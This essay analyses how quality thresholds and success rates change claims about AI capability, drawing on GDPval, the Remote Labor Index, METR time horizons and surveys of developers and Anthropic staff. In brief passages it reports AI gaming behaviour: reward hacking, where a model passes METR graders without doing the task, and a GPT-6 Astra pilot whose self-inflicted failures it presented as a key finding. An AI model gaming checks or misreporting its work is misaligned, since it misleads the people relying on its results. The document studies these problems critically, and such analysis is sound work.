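GDPval and the RLI set similar thresholds, so most of the gap between 39% and 1.7% must come from the tasks and the agents' working conditions. Both compare the AI's work with a professional's and count a tie as a success. The RLI's threshold may even be slightly easier to meet, because its evaluators fail work for "significantly lower quality", whereas a GDPval expert can prefer the professional's version because it is slightly better. Applying the RLI's majority vote to GPT-5's GDPval results would probably change the 39% by only a few points.

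Working conditions seem to explain little of it. After the RLI team extended the time limit and installed more software, Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4%. On GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 better tools, detailed instructions to check its files, and a way to choose the best of four attempts. The instructions raised its win rate by about 5 percentage points.

Brand and Burnham point to two differences in the tasks: the RLI's take people longer, and they mostly involve pictures, sound and video, where AI is weaker. Length is probably less important. On GDPval, the models did worse on longer tasks, but the Center for AI Safety found that success on the RLI doesn't fall as human working time rises. The models fail at some work that a professional does quickly, such as writing down music by ear, but take only a few minutes to finish some coding that would take a person hours.

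The kind of task also matters within GDPval. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) gives Claude Opus 4.1 a win rate of 14% for plain text and 48% for PowerPoint presentations. The occupations differ too, so the file format can't explain the whole gap. Even so, AI doesn't do well at everything written or badly at everything visual. The RLI's particular difficulty probably comes from having to operate design software and notice by eye or ear what went wrong.

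The threshold can change the verdict even when the tasks stay the same. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate the GPT-5 work that had lost to a professional's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". In 23%, the expert disagreed with the first verdict and preferred GPT-5's version. The remaining 48% or so were "acceptable but subpar", meaning that someone could use the work but the professional's was stronger.

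These ratings give a rough score for a lower threshold, "usable". GPT-5 would pass on the 39% that it won or tied, and on about 71% of the 61% that it lost:

0.39 + 0.71 × 0.61 ≈ 0.82

| Tasks | Threshold | GPT-5's score |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Usable | About 82% |
| GDPval | As good as a professional's | 39% |
| RLI | As good as a professional's and acceptable to a client | 1.7% |

Lowering the threshold on GDPval changes the score by about 43 points, and switching to the RLI's projects and working conditions changes it by about 37. The 82% is probably a little high, because it counts everything GPT-5 won or tied as usable, which nobody checked. Still, changing only the threshold can change the finding from "usually loses to professionals" to "usually does the job."

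A lower threshold would help less on the RLI. Across the systems tested at launch, 35.7% of the deliverables were incomplete and 17.6% had corrupted, empty or otherwise unusable files, and some had both faults. Almost any client would reject that work. Poor quality affected 45.6%, and a less demanding client might forgive it in some cases.

The choice of threshold also changes how much time the AI saves. A professional takes 404 minutes on average to do a GDPval task. GPT-5 takes under five, and the professional then takes 109 minutes to review its work. If they redo everything that isn't as good as their own work, which is 61% of tasks, the expected time is about 5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes, and they work 1.12 times as fast as they would without the AI. If they use anything acceptable, they redo only 18% of tasks, the expected time falls to about 186 minutes, and they work more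 than twice as fast. The same model could therefore be much more useful to a company with modest standards than to a demanding one.

### Meeting two-thirds of the requirements

Partial scores can make unfinished work look nearly finished. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. But Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

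Some faults matter far more than others. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, and presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. An evaluator using a checklist might deduct only a couple of points for this, but a reader who believed the finding would be badly misled.

Meeting every requirement is also much harder than meeting most of them. Suppose a task has ten requirements and the AI has a 65% chance of meeting each one, independently. It would meet all ten about 1.3% of the time (0.65^10). It would need about a 93% chance on each requirement to have an even chance of meeting them all. Real requirements aren't independent, so the AI would do somewhat better than this. Still, raising its chance on each requirement from 65% to 80% could leave most tasks unfinished.

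The success rate in Epoch AI's results is zero partly because of how the team chose the tasks. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. If a team drops each task once AI can do it, the success rate on the remaining tasks will stay near zero however good AI becomes. Anyone writing a question based on such a list should fix the list in advance.

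### The compiler, the browser and the proof

A company can choose which finished project to announce and how to describe success, whereas benchmark designers choose the tasks before they see the results.

In early 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude agents had written a C compiler, and Cursor, a maker of coding tools, announced that AI agents had written a web browser. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, cites both, along with a port of a large game, as work that would take people many weeks or months. Cotra, who works at METR, writes that the agents did it "not perfectly", but better than most people expected. This is good evidence that forecasters had underestimated AI, but it doesn't show whether anyone should use the compiler or the browser.

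For a compiler, "works" could mean that it translates one chosen program correctly, that it passes a public set of tests, or that developers could use it in place of GCC. Demanding zero defects would be unfair, since Yang and colleagues made every compiler they tested crash. A fairer test would be to run Csmith on Claude's compiler and on GCC for a week each and compare the number of distinct failures.

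A browser is harder to judge because websites depend on a huge number of small behaviours. A page can look right while its login form does nothing. Displaying a few well-known pages is therefore a much weaker standard than letting someone do a day's work in the browser.

Cotra describes these tasks as very well-specified, which gave the agents a large advantage. C has a written standard, and a developer who doubts a result can run the same code through GCC and compare. An AI that writes software for a shopkeeper has no written standard to follow and no existing program to compare against. GPT-5 did worse on GDPval when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data. The main reason was that it struggled to work out the missing context.

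The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the biggest announcement of late 2026, had the clearest specification of all, but it did not have to be useful to a customer.

### A checklist for auditing an announcement

Someone who has to decide whether an AI really finished a project should ask the following questions.

1. Who wrote the specification, and when? A company that describes success only after seeing the program can hardly fail. The auditor should look for a dated document and check who made the decisions in it.

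2. What tests or reference programs did the AI have? If it could run the tests while it worked, the auditor needs new ones. An existing open-source program may also have been in the AI's training data. Epoch AI screened its programs for this and found that the AI recreated several it showed no sign of having memorized, and failed on some that it had.

3. What did people do? The answer should cover hours and expertise, and whether anyone wrote tests, repaired code or told the agents which approach to take.

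4. How many attempts did the company discard? An AI that succeeds one time in ten has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts (1 − 0.9^20). An announcement of that success would be true, but would say little about the next project.

5. Can an outsider build and run it? The auditor should start from the published files on a clean computer, and open every part of the work instead of only the part in the demonstration. GPT-5.5's bathroom would have failed here. This is also the time to check how much of the job the program passes to existing software.

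6. What doesn't work? A list of known defects is a good sign, because it means somebody looked. An AI's own report isn't enough, as GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment shows.

7. Who uses it? Epoch AI now partly automates chart-making in its daily work, which is better evidence of acceptance than a high score from a judge. If a program has no users, "production ready" is still a forecast.

Here is how two of the better-documented cases do:

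| | gotree | Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Behaviour of an existing program | Formal statement that was already in Lean's library |
| Tests or reference | The original's output, plus hidden tests | A proof checker |
| Human help | None during the run | A mathematician guided the approach for much of the way |
| Discarded attempts | Epoch AI describes the best-scoring attempts | Unknown |
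| Independent build | Epoch AI ran the hidden tests | Outsiders compiled and checked it |
| Known defects | One failed test in 2,001 | None in the logic, but very hard to read |
| Real users | None known | Not applicable |

Both cases hold up well as claims of correctness, but neither is evidence that an AI can take a customer's vague request and deliver something the customer will keep using. The question about discarded attempts is often the hardest for outsiders to answer. Without an answer, readers can take an announcement as proof that AI can do the project at least once, but they need another source for the success rate.

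### "90 percent of the code"

Some well-known claims have no quality threshold. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, forecast that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months. Although the forecast has a number and a date, it could refer to Anthropic's code or the whole world's, and it could include code that a programmer rewrites or deletes the next day.

jessicata took September 2025 as the latest deadline and scored the forecast "False in the relevant sense", adding that the number of lines isn't a relevant metric. That is a reasonable judgment, since AI can produce a great many lines that nobody needs. It also means that the verdict depends on a standard the reviewer had to supply, and a reviewer who was happy to count lines would have needed different evidence.

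In October 2026, Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. This makes the forecast look less outlandish than it did in 2025, at least for companies that build AI. But it doesn't reverse jessicata's verdict, because it covers only one company, a year after the deadline.

Infobae's October 2026 article on the filing also reports that each engineer's daily code contributions were over 45 times the 2024 level, which helps to interpret the 90%. If engineers wrote as much by hand as before and Claude added everything else, Claude's share would be 44/45, or about 98%. So the share could pass 90% without Claude replacing any code that a person would have written. A large share could come from AI doing the engineers' old work, or from AI adding a lot of code that nobody would previously have paid for.

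A usable version of the forecast would name the company, the unit and a test of quality. One example is "Of the lines of code that Anthropic merges in January 2027 and still uses six months later, will AI have written at least 90%, with no human edits before the merge?" The six-month wait excludes code that engineers soon discard, and the rule about edits keeps code that a person had to repair from counting as AI-written. Anthropic would have to publish the figures, so the question should also state how it will be resolved if Anthropic doesn't.

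## Reading a task horizon with the threshold in view

Unlike Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of the code, a task horizon has a quality threshold. Readers rarely notice it because it is written into the programs that grade the tasks. METR publishes a length of time and a success rate, such as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50%, and neither number shows how good the work had to be.

### How METR measures a horizon

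METR begins with a fixed set of tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The longest would take a person about 30 hours. Each task has written instructions and an automated grader.

METR then estimates how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task completed once in one hour and once in four hours counts as a two-hour task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that about four people typically try each task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable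 times and used an expert's estimate instead.

The AI then attempts each task six times. Human reviewers check runs that look like reward hacking (getting past the grader without doing the job) and correct the scores. Finally, METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that gives the chance of success at each task length. The 50% horizon is the task length where the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length where it crosses 80%.

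A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works. AI agents usually finish several times faster than people. The two hours also reflect a newcomer's pace, since METR compares its human testers to a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project could often do the same job sooner.

### Reliability and quality are separate settings

The 80% horizon requires more reliability than the 50% horizon but uses the same quality threshold. Suppose one of METR's tasks were the shopkeeper's invoicing program, and its grader tested only common date formats. An AI that delivered the version with the date crash in all six of its runs would get full marks each time, and those runs would lengthen both its 50% and 80% horizons.

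To raise the quality threshold, METR would have to change the graders. That would also change the human times, because METR counts only the human attempts that pass. A professional may take longer to write code that a maintainer would merge than code that satisfies the current grader.

A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks could mean that the AI succeeds half the time at every task, or that it always succeeds at half of them and never at the rest. METR found that GPT-5 fell between these two cases. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the others.

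Letting the AI try again may help less than a 50% success rate suggests. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of six attempts would succeed 98% of the time (1 − 0.5^6). GPT-5 succeeded at least once on only about two-thirds of these tasks. A question that requires AI to do something "reliably" should therefore state whether the success rate applies to repeated attempts at one project or to many different projects.

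### From 50% to 80% and 99%

METR's curve makes it possible to convert a horizon at one success rate into a horizon at another. If an AI succeeds with probability *p*, its odds of success are *p*/(1 − *p*), and statisticians call the natural logarithm of those odds logit(*p*). The curve assumes that this quantity falls by the same amount each time the task doubles in length:

logit(*p*) = *a* − *b* × log2(task length)

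Here *a* reflects how capable the AI is, and *b* is how much the log-odds fall with each doubling. At 50% the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so log2 of the 50% horizon equals *a*/*b*. Solving for the task length at any other success rate gives:

log2(horizon at *p*) = log2(50% horizon) − logit(*p*)/*b*

Two horizons for the same AI are enough to find *b*. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) records that when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR put its horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%. The first is 5.48 times the second, or 2.454 doublings. Since logit(0.8) is 1.386, *b* is 1.386/2.454, or about 0.565. Each doubling of task length multiplies GPT-5's odds of success by about 0.57, so its success rate falls from 50% at 2 hours 17 minutes to 36% at 4 hours 34 minutes.

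For 99% success, the logit is 4.595. Dividing it by 0.565 gives 8.13 halvings, which shorten the horizon from 137 minutes to about 29 seconds.

The result depends heavily on *b*. Cotra gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. For illustration, suppose that an AI with this 50% horizon has an 80% horizon of 70 minutes. Its *b* would be about 0.41, and the formula would give these horizons:

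| Success rate | GPT-5 | AI with 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 12 hours |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 70 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 95% | 3.7 minutes | 5.1 minutes |
| 99% | 29 seconds | 19 seconds |

At 50%, the second AI can do tasks five times as long as GPT-5 can. At 99%, its horizon is slightly shorter than GPT-5's. A much stronger AI is unlikely to be worse at very short tasks, so the result in the last row is probably due more to the curve than to the AI's ability.

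METR's usual method fits a separate *b* for each AI. Nguyen and Fithian found that a version with one *b* for all AIs, which a METR researcher had already tried, generally predicts results better on tasks left out of the fit. If the 12-hour AI had GPT-5's *b*, its 80% horizon would be 2 hours 11 minutes and its 99% horizon about two and a half minutes. This statistical choice changes the 99% horizon by a factor of eight without changing the 50% horizon.

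METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and hard to time people on. The results would also depend much more on method and on broken tasks. If the grader were broken in two tasks out of every hundred, a perfect AI would score 98% and have no 99% horizon. Still, METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, since its 50% and 80% trends are very similar.

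METR's published horizons can't settle a forecasting question that defines "reliably" as 95% or 99%. The creator of the Manifold market on refactoring wanted about 95%, and at that level the formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of less than four minutes. An 80% requirement is easier to use because METR publishes the horizon for it.

### The same code with maintainers as judges

METR has also held the reliability level at 50% and changed the quality threshold. In an appendix to its blinded maintainer study, it fitted one set of curves to the results of SWE-bench Verified's tests and another to the maintainers' decisions. It estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at about 50 minutes using the tests and about 8 minutes using the maintainers' decisions.

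| AI | 50% horizon, automated tests | 50% horizon, maintainers would merge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The threshold affects how models rank as well as how high they score. GPT-5 ranks second when judged by the tests but ties for last when judged by the maintainers, who often objected to the quality of its code.

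METR considers the difference in level robust but is less confident in the exact minutes. SWE-bench gives human times only as ranges, such as 15 minutes to an hour, and METR used the geometric mean of each range. The tasks also cover a narrow span of lengths, so some of the horizons fall where there is little data. METR draws no conclusion about whether horizons grow more slowly under maintainer review, because the 95% interval for the difference in doubling time runs from −158 months to 2 months.

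The maintainers' strictness may account for some of the gap. The curves seem to use their raw decisions, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human work that their projects had already merged. An AI whose work they accept half the time has 74% of the human acceptance rate (0.50/0.68), so the 8-minute figure reflects a stricter standard than a 50% horizon measured against human work would.

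The two settings have effects of similar size. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% divides GPT-5's horizon by about 5.5, and having maintainers judge the code instead of tests divides Claude Sonnet 4.5's by about 6. If the effects multiply, someone who needs mergeable code four times out of five should divide a test-based 50% horizon by more than 30. This estimate is crude because the two factors come from different models and different tasks.

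### Testing the number with other methods

Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians, reanalyzed METR's results for 26 AIs on the 228 tasks. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian let that amount vary, and found that difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Getting from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

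Their curves predicted results on left-out tasks better than the straight-line version did on all 12 measures they used. Most of the improvement was for AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest AIs, the methods gave almost the same curves.

The flat stretch is a problem for the formula where forecasters are likely to use it. GPT-5's implied horizons at 80%, 90% and 95% all lie between 2 and 30 minutes. Where the curve is nearly flat, a tiny change in the success rate means a large change in task length, so these horizons could easily be several times too long or too short. The drop from 50 minutes to 8 may also sound worse than it is, if SWE-bench's issues follow a similar pattern. The 24-point gap in success rates avoids this problem because it doesn't need to be converted into minutes.

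Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each AI's estimated ability without converting it into human time. Once rescaled, their plot was almost identical to METR's chart. That chart therefore seems to be a good record of which AIs are more capable and by how much, even where its minutes shouldn't be taken literally. Nguyen and Fithian assume that the tasks represent real work, so their analysis doesn't test whether the graders set the right quality threshold.

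A second reanalysis concentrates on the human times. METR treats the time for each task as exact, although it may come from a few people or from an expert's guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through to the horizons. The growth rate held up well, with doubling times moving by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less stable:

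- Including the uncertainty in human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%.
- Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A task that several people gave up on is harder than the times of those who finished suggest.
- A consistent error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down.

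An error of that last kind would turn a 12-hour horizon into anything from about 5 to 28 hours. It wouldn't affect the doubling time, because multiplying every horizon by the same number moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. A bias that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler suspects that METR's stronger testers did the harder tasks, which could cause such a bias, but would need more data from METR to check.

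The growth rate is more sensitive to which tasks METR includes. When METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1, it added 73 tasks, removed 15, changed 53 others, and also changed the software for running them. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model's abilities had changed.

The data are weakest for long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR timed people on only five of those. Cotra reports that the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Khoja's proposed threshold of eight hours at 50% falls inside that interval, so a resolver would answer "yes" based on the central estimate but would have to wait if they wanted 95% confidence. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with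 this set of tasks.

### METR's November 2026 update

METR needed longer tasks and also wanted tasks that an automated grader can't mark well. It introduced both on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Drawing on a report by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task the best models can handle doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Time Horizon 1.1 gives a slightly longer doubling time of 131 days, or 4.3 months.

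The models did worse where success depends on judgment. In one exercise, they designed new evaluations of AI. METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another, the models rated philosophical arguments less well than humans did.

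Even these results depend on where the bar is. Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. An evaluation can presumably clear that bar and still not be one METR would use, just as a code change can pass its tests without being worth merging. Someone who heard only that no design was useful would miss a year of clear improvement, but the rating alone might suggest that METR had begun to hand this work to AI.

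Nobody has yet established a reliable trend for the judgment tasks. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Readers therefore can't assume that the 3.6-month doubling time holds for work that a human has to judge.

### Naam's argument from real work

The writer Ramez Naam thinks that horizons on real work are far shorter and grow more slowly. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares METR-style horizons with figures on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's figures come from a post about its own research, and Google's come from the model card (a public technical description) for Gemini 4 Argon.

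METR's old chart ended with Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. For later models, Naam converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into estimated METR horizons. At 80% success and for matching models, the converted horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. For the best AI available on 1 September, it is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. Dividing 26.7 hours by those ratios gives real-work horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

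OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November, measures how coding agents speed up the company's research and where they remain uneven. Its agents finish 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Newsroom America reports that OpenAI found its models weaker on tasks from its employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original set.

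The 46% also shows how much of Naam's ratio comes from the choice of reliability level. The middle of the two-to-four-hour range is about 2.8 hours. If the success rate is 46% there and 80% at 12 minutes, the formula gives a *b* of about 0.40 and a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours. A 40-hour work week is about 18 times that, compared with the ratio of 133 at 80%. This is only a rough check, because the figures come from different months and perhaps different models, but the gap is large even at 50%.

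Part of the 18-fold gap may come from how METR and OpenAI measure human time. METR times newcomers, whereas OpenAI is presumably thinking of its own researchers, who know the code. If a newcomer would need four times as long, a two-hour task at OpenAI would be an eight-hour task on METR's scale, and the gap would shrink to a factor of between 4 and 5.

Naam lists three objections from critics, including that the Epoch Capabilities Index might not be the ideal measure. This is a fair complaint about the exact ratios, because the 26.7-hour horizon at 80% is extrapolated from other benchmarks rather than measured by METR. But the complaint can't explain why OpenAI's agents fail more than half of its two-to-four-hour tasks.

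Another possibility is that Anthropic, which has published much less about its internal work, may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. The public models give little support for this. On Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0, Claude Opus 5.5 scored less than three points higher than GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's unreleased models could be further ahead, but then they would be a poor guide to what OpenAI's researchers can delegate.

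The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. An employee may ask an agent for something nobody could do with the information provided, and that request counts as a failure however capable the agent is. If 15% of requests are like this, the agent must succeed at 94% of the possible ones (0.80/0.85) to succeed at 80% overall. With GPT-5's *b*, that would make the 80% horizon about 5.5 times shorter, but the 50% horizon only about 1.5 times shorter. If more than 20% of requests were impossible, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon. Naam's choice of 80% is therefore the most exposed to this problem.

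Whether to exclude impossible requests depends on what the forecaster wants to know. They don't belong in a measure of the AI's ability. But a company that wants to know how often it will get finished work back should count them, since its employees will keep making them.

Naam also argues that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. This is weaker evidence, because a doubling time of 3.6 months implies only a 2.2-fold increase over four months, and researchers tend to hand over harder work as agents improve. OpenAI's earlier post, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (6 September 2026), describes agents taking on increasingly complex tasks and succeeding more often. If the two-hour tasks of October were harder than those of June, growth in the horizon would understate how much the agents had improved.

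That September post also announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The 46% result on tasks of two to four hours came two months later. The two claims are compatible because the definition of an intern includes no success rate and covers only well-defined tasks. A reader who took the announcement to mean that agents could usually do several days of a researcher's work would have been badly misled.

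Naam is right that a METR horizon isn't the length of assignment an employer can safely hand over. METR gives much the same warning on its own page, where it says that its tasks are "cleaner" than real work and that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running tests. The chart measures success on specified, automatically graded tasks, so "wrong" is too strong a word for it, but many of the conclusions people draw from it are wrong.

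### Cotra's argument from well-specified projects

A measured horizon can also understate what agents can do on some projects. In March 2026, Cotra argued that agents already seemed to have a horizon of more than 100 hours on extremely well-specified software projects, such as the compiler and the browser. The best measured horizon on METR's tasks was then about 12 hours. In January, Cotra had predicted that this figure would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but after seeing Claude Opus 4.6 thought that over 100 hours was more likely.

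METR's task set had 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours. Cotra reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time but only four reliably. With so few hard tasks left, the data can't distinguish well between a 20-hour horizon and a 60-hour one.

Cotra also doubts that "a month of work" means the same kind of thing as "an hour of work". Several people can't usefully split the debugging of one failing test, because each step depends on the last. But a month-long project often divides into parts, such as a checkout page and an inventory panel, that different people can build at the same time. If a project that would take one person years is mostly a collection of shorter tasks, an AI that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on a project of any size, with some agents planning the work and others carrying it out.

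Cotra expects that splitting a large project into short tasks probably won't fully work, because people working on the project benefit from understanding the whole of it. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who lack that understanding might itself take two months. METR's rules already count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as a thousand-hour task.

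If a project has 20 parts that all have to work, an AI needs a 96.6% success rate on each part to have an even chance of finishing. The same calculation applies to the 20 proofs in Marcus and Brundage's bet. METR has no measurements at that success rate. The AI can do much better if it notices and repairs the parts that failed, but for that it needs a dependable way to tell good work from bad.

An agent can keep correcting itself for weeks if tests cover nearly everything that matters. In a compiler project, for example, it can check its work against GCC. But if the standard is in the client's head, as it is for the shopkeeper, the agent may not find out that a part has failed until somebody complains about an invoice. This difference probably explains much of the gap between Cotra's 100 hours and Naam's 12 minutes.

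## Asking practitioners whether AI can do the work

The graders determine the quality threshold in METR's tests, but in most surveys each respondent uses their own. The percentage who say AI can do a job therefore depends partly on how strict the respondents are.

### Developers on trust and "almost right" code

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs one of the largest developer surveys, and about 49,000 people took part in 2025. According to ADTmag (2026), 33% of developers trusted the accuracy of AI tools, 46% distrusted it, and only 3% trusted it highly. Google's DORA programme, which studies how software teams work, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals that year (Salva, 2025, *How are developers using AI?*). According to TechTarget, 70% of them trusted AI output at least "somewhat".

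The two groups may have differed less than these numbers suggest. Stack Overflow's scale has a neutral middle, which the remaining 21% presumably chose. The middle answer on DORA's scale is "somewhat", and the 70% who trust AI include the people who chose it. Only 24% of DORA's respondents chose the stronger answers, "a lot" or "a great deal". DORA's results could therefore support a headline that most professionals trust AI or one that only about a quarter do.

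Neither survey specifies what work the AI would be trusted to do. A developer may trust an AI to rename a variable but not to change the payment system, and has to combine those judgments into one answer. Trust is also different from usefulness. In the DORA survey, 59% of respondents reported better code quality, although 30% trusted AI "a little" or "not at all". People can get good results from a tool they don't trust if they check its work.

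The Stack Overflow item closest to a quality threshold is "AI solutions that are almost right, but not quite". ADTmag reports that 66% of respondents chose this as a problem they encounter, and 45.2% chose the extra time it takes to debug AI code. Work that is almost right falls just short of whatever the developer had in mind. The 66% is a share of developers, so it doesn't show how often AI code falls short. Someone who gives an AI 200 tasks a year has a 98% chance of getting at least one almost-right answer even if only 2% of the answers are like that (1 − 0.98^200).

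The published figures are inconsistent. In a blog post about the results, Stack Overflow (2025) gives 45% for "almost right" answers and 66% for time spent fixing them, roughly the reverse of the item-by-item results. The post also puts trust at 29% instead of 33%.

Changes in wording can also make answers from different years hard to compare. Until 2025, Stack Overflow asked whether people used AI tools "in your development process". According to Our World in Data, in 2026 it asked about "AI tools or AI agents in your role at work". A developer who uses a chatbot only to write emails could answer no to the first question and yes to the second, so part of any rise in 2026 may come from the new wording.

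People who use AI more also trust it more. In a smaller survey by Stack Overflow (2026), 47% of weekly users named lack of trust in the results as a barrier to learning with AI, compared with 38% of daily users. Daily use may build trust, or people who already trust AI may use it more often.

### What employees can "fully delegate"

A vague question is no clearer to Anthropic's staff, even though they know their tools much better than most developers do. For *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025), Huang and colleagues asked 132 of the company's engineers and researchers in August 2025 how much of their work they could "fully delegate" to Claude. More than half answered between 0% and 20%, although respondents used Claude in about 60% of their work on average. Huang and colleagues note that people could read the phrase in different ways. Some may have meant work that needs no checking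 at all, and others work that needs only light oversight.

Suppose an engineer uses Claude for 60% of their work and spends a few minutes reading each result. The share they fully delegate is zero under the strict reading but could be 60% under the looser one. A rise in the average answer from one year to the next could mean that Claude had improved, or that engineers had stopped counting a quick read as checking.

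A year later, Anthropic used its own models' ratings, rather than employees' judgment, to estimate how much of its AI research and development work Claude had "led" under human supervision. Its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development put the share at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February.

If Anthropic rates with the same model and instructions every month, the standard stays the same, which is hard to achieve with 132 people. But that standard could still be too lenient. The Center for AI Safety's AI judge passed newer models more than twice as often as human evaluators did. There is no evidence that Anthropic's raters are also too lenient. If they were, to the same degree, the 26% would be closer to 10%.

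"Led" is also a lower threshold than "fully delegated", because a person still supervises. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and that research will plausibly be close to full automation by the end of that year. The mid-2027 prediction continues a trend in one measure, but the year-end prediction switches to a higher threshold, because Claude could lead every project and still need a supervisor on each. The claim that Claude writes over 90% of Anthropic's code uses a third, even lower threshold.

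### Could it replace an entry-level researcher?

Anthropic has also asked staff a more demanding question when it releases a model. Its safety policy had a threshold for AI that could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". The company used to rule this out mainly with automated tests, but by late 2025 its models were passing most of them, so it relied more on employees' judgment. It publishes the results in system cards, which describe a developer's tests of a new model.

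| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 18, mostly heavy users | 16, from a wider range of roles | 18 |
| Could already replace an entry-level researcher | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Could with three months of work on the software around it | Not reported | 3 thought it likely | 4 gave it a 50% chance |
| Follow-up | None reported | All five who gave a high answer | None |

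Anthropic recruited testers for Opus 4.5 mainly from the 30 employees who used its coding tool most, and had them spend over two hours trying the model on their own work. None thought it had crossed the threshold, though two called it a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with serious caveats.

The Opus 4.6 survey is the most useful of the three because Anthropic followed up with all five people who had given high answers. Several had given answers that seemed to conflict, such as saying that the model could replace an entry-level researcher, or soon would, but also that it probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help, or that it barely sped up their own work. Anthropic reports that all five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection.

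The share who thought the model had reached the threshold, or would within three months, fell from 31% to apparently zero, although the model hadn't changed. The respondents work at an AI company and were answering a question about research in their own field. Developers answering a one-line question in an online survey probably disagree at least as much about what the question means.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that one of the five never directly answered the clarified question. Anthropic had told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and had counted the missing answer as a no. The zero therefore reflects 15 people who answered no and one who didn't directly answer.

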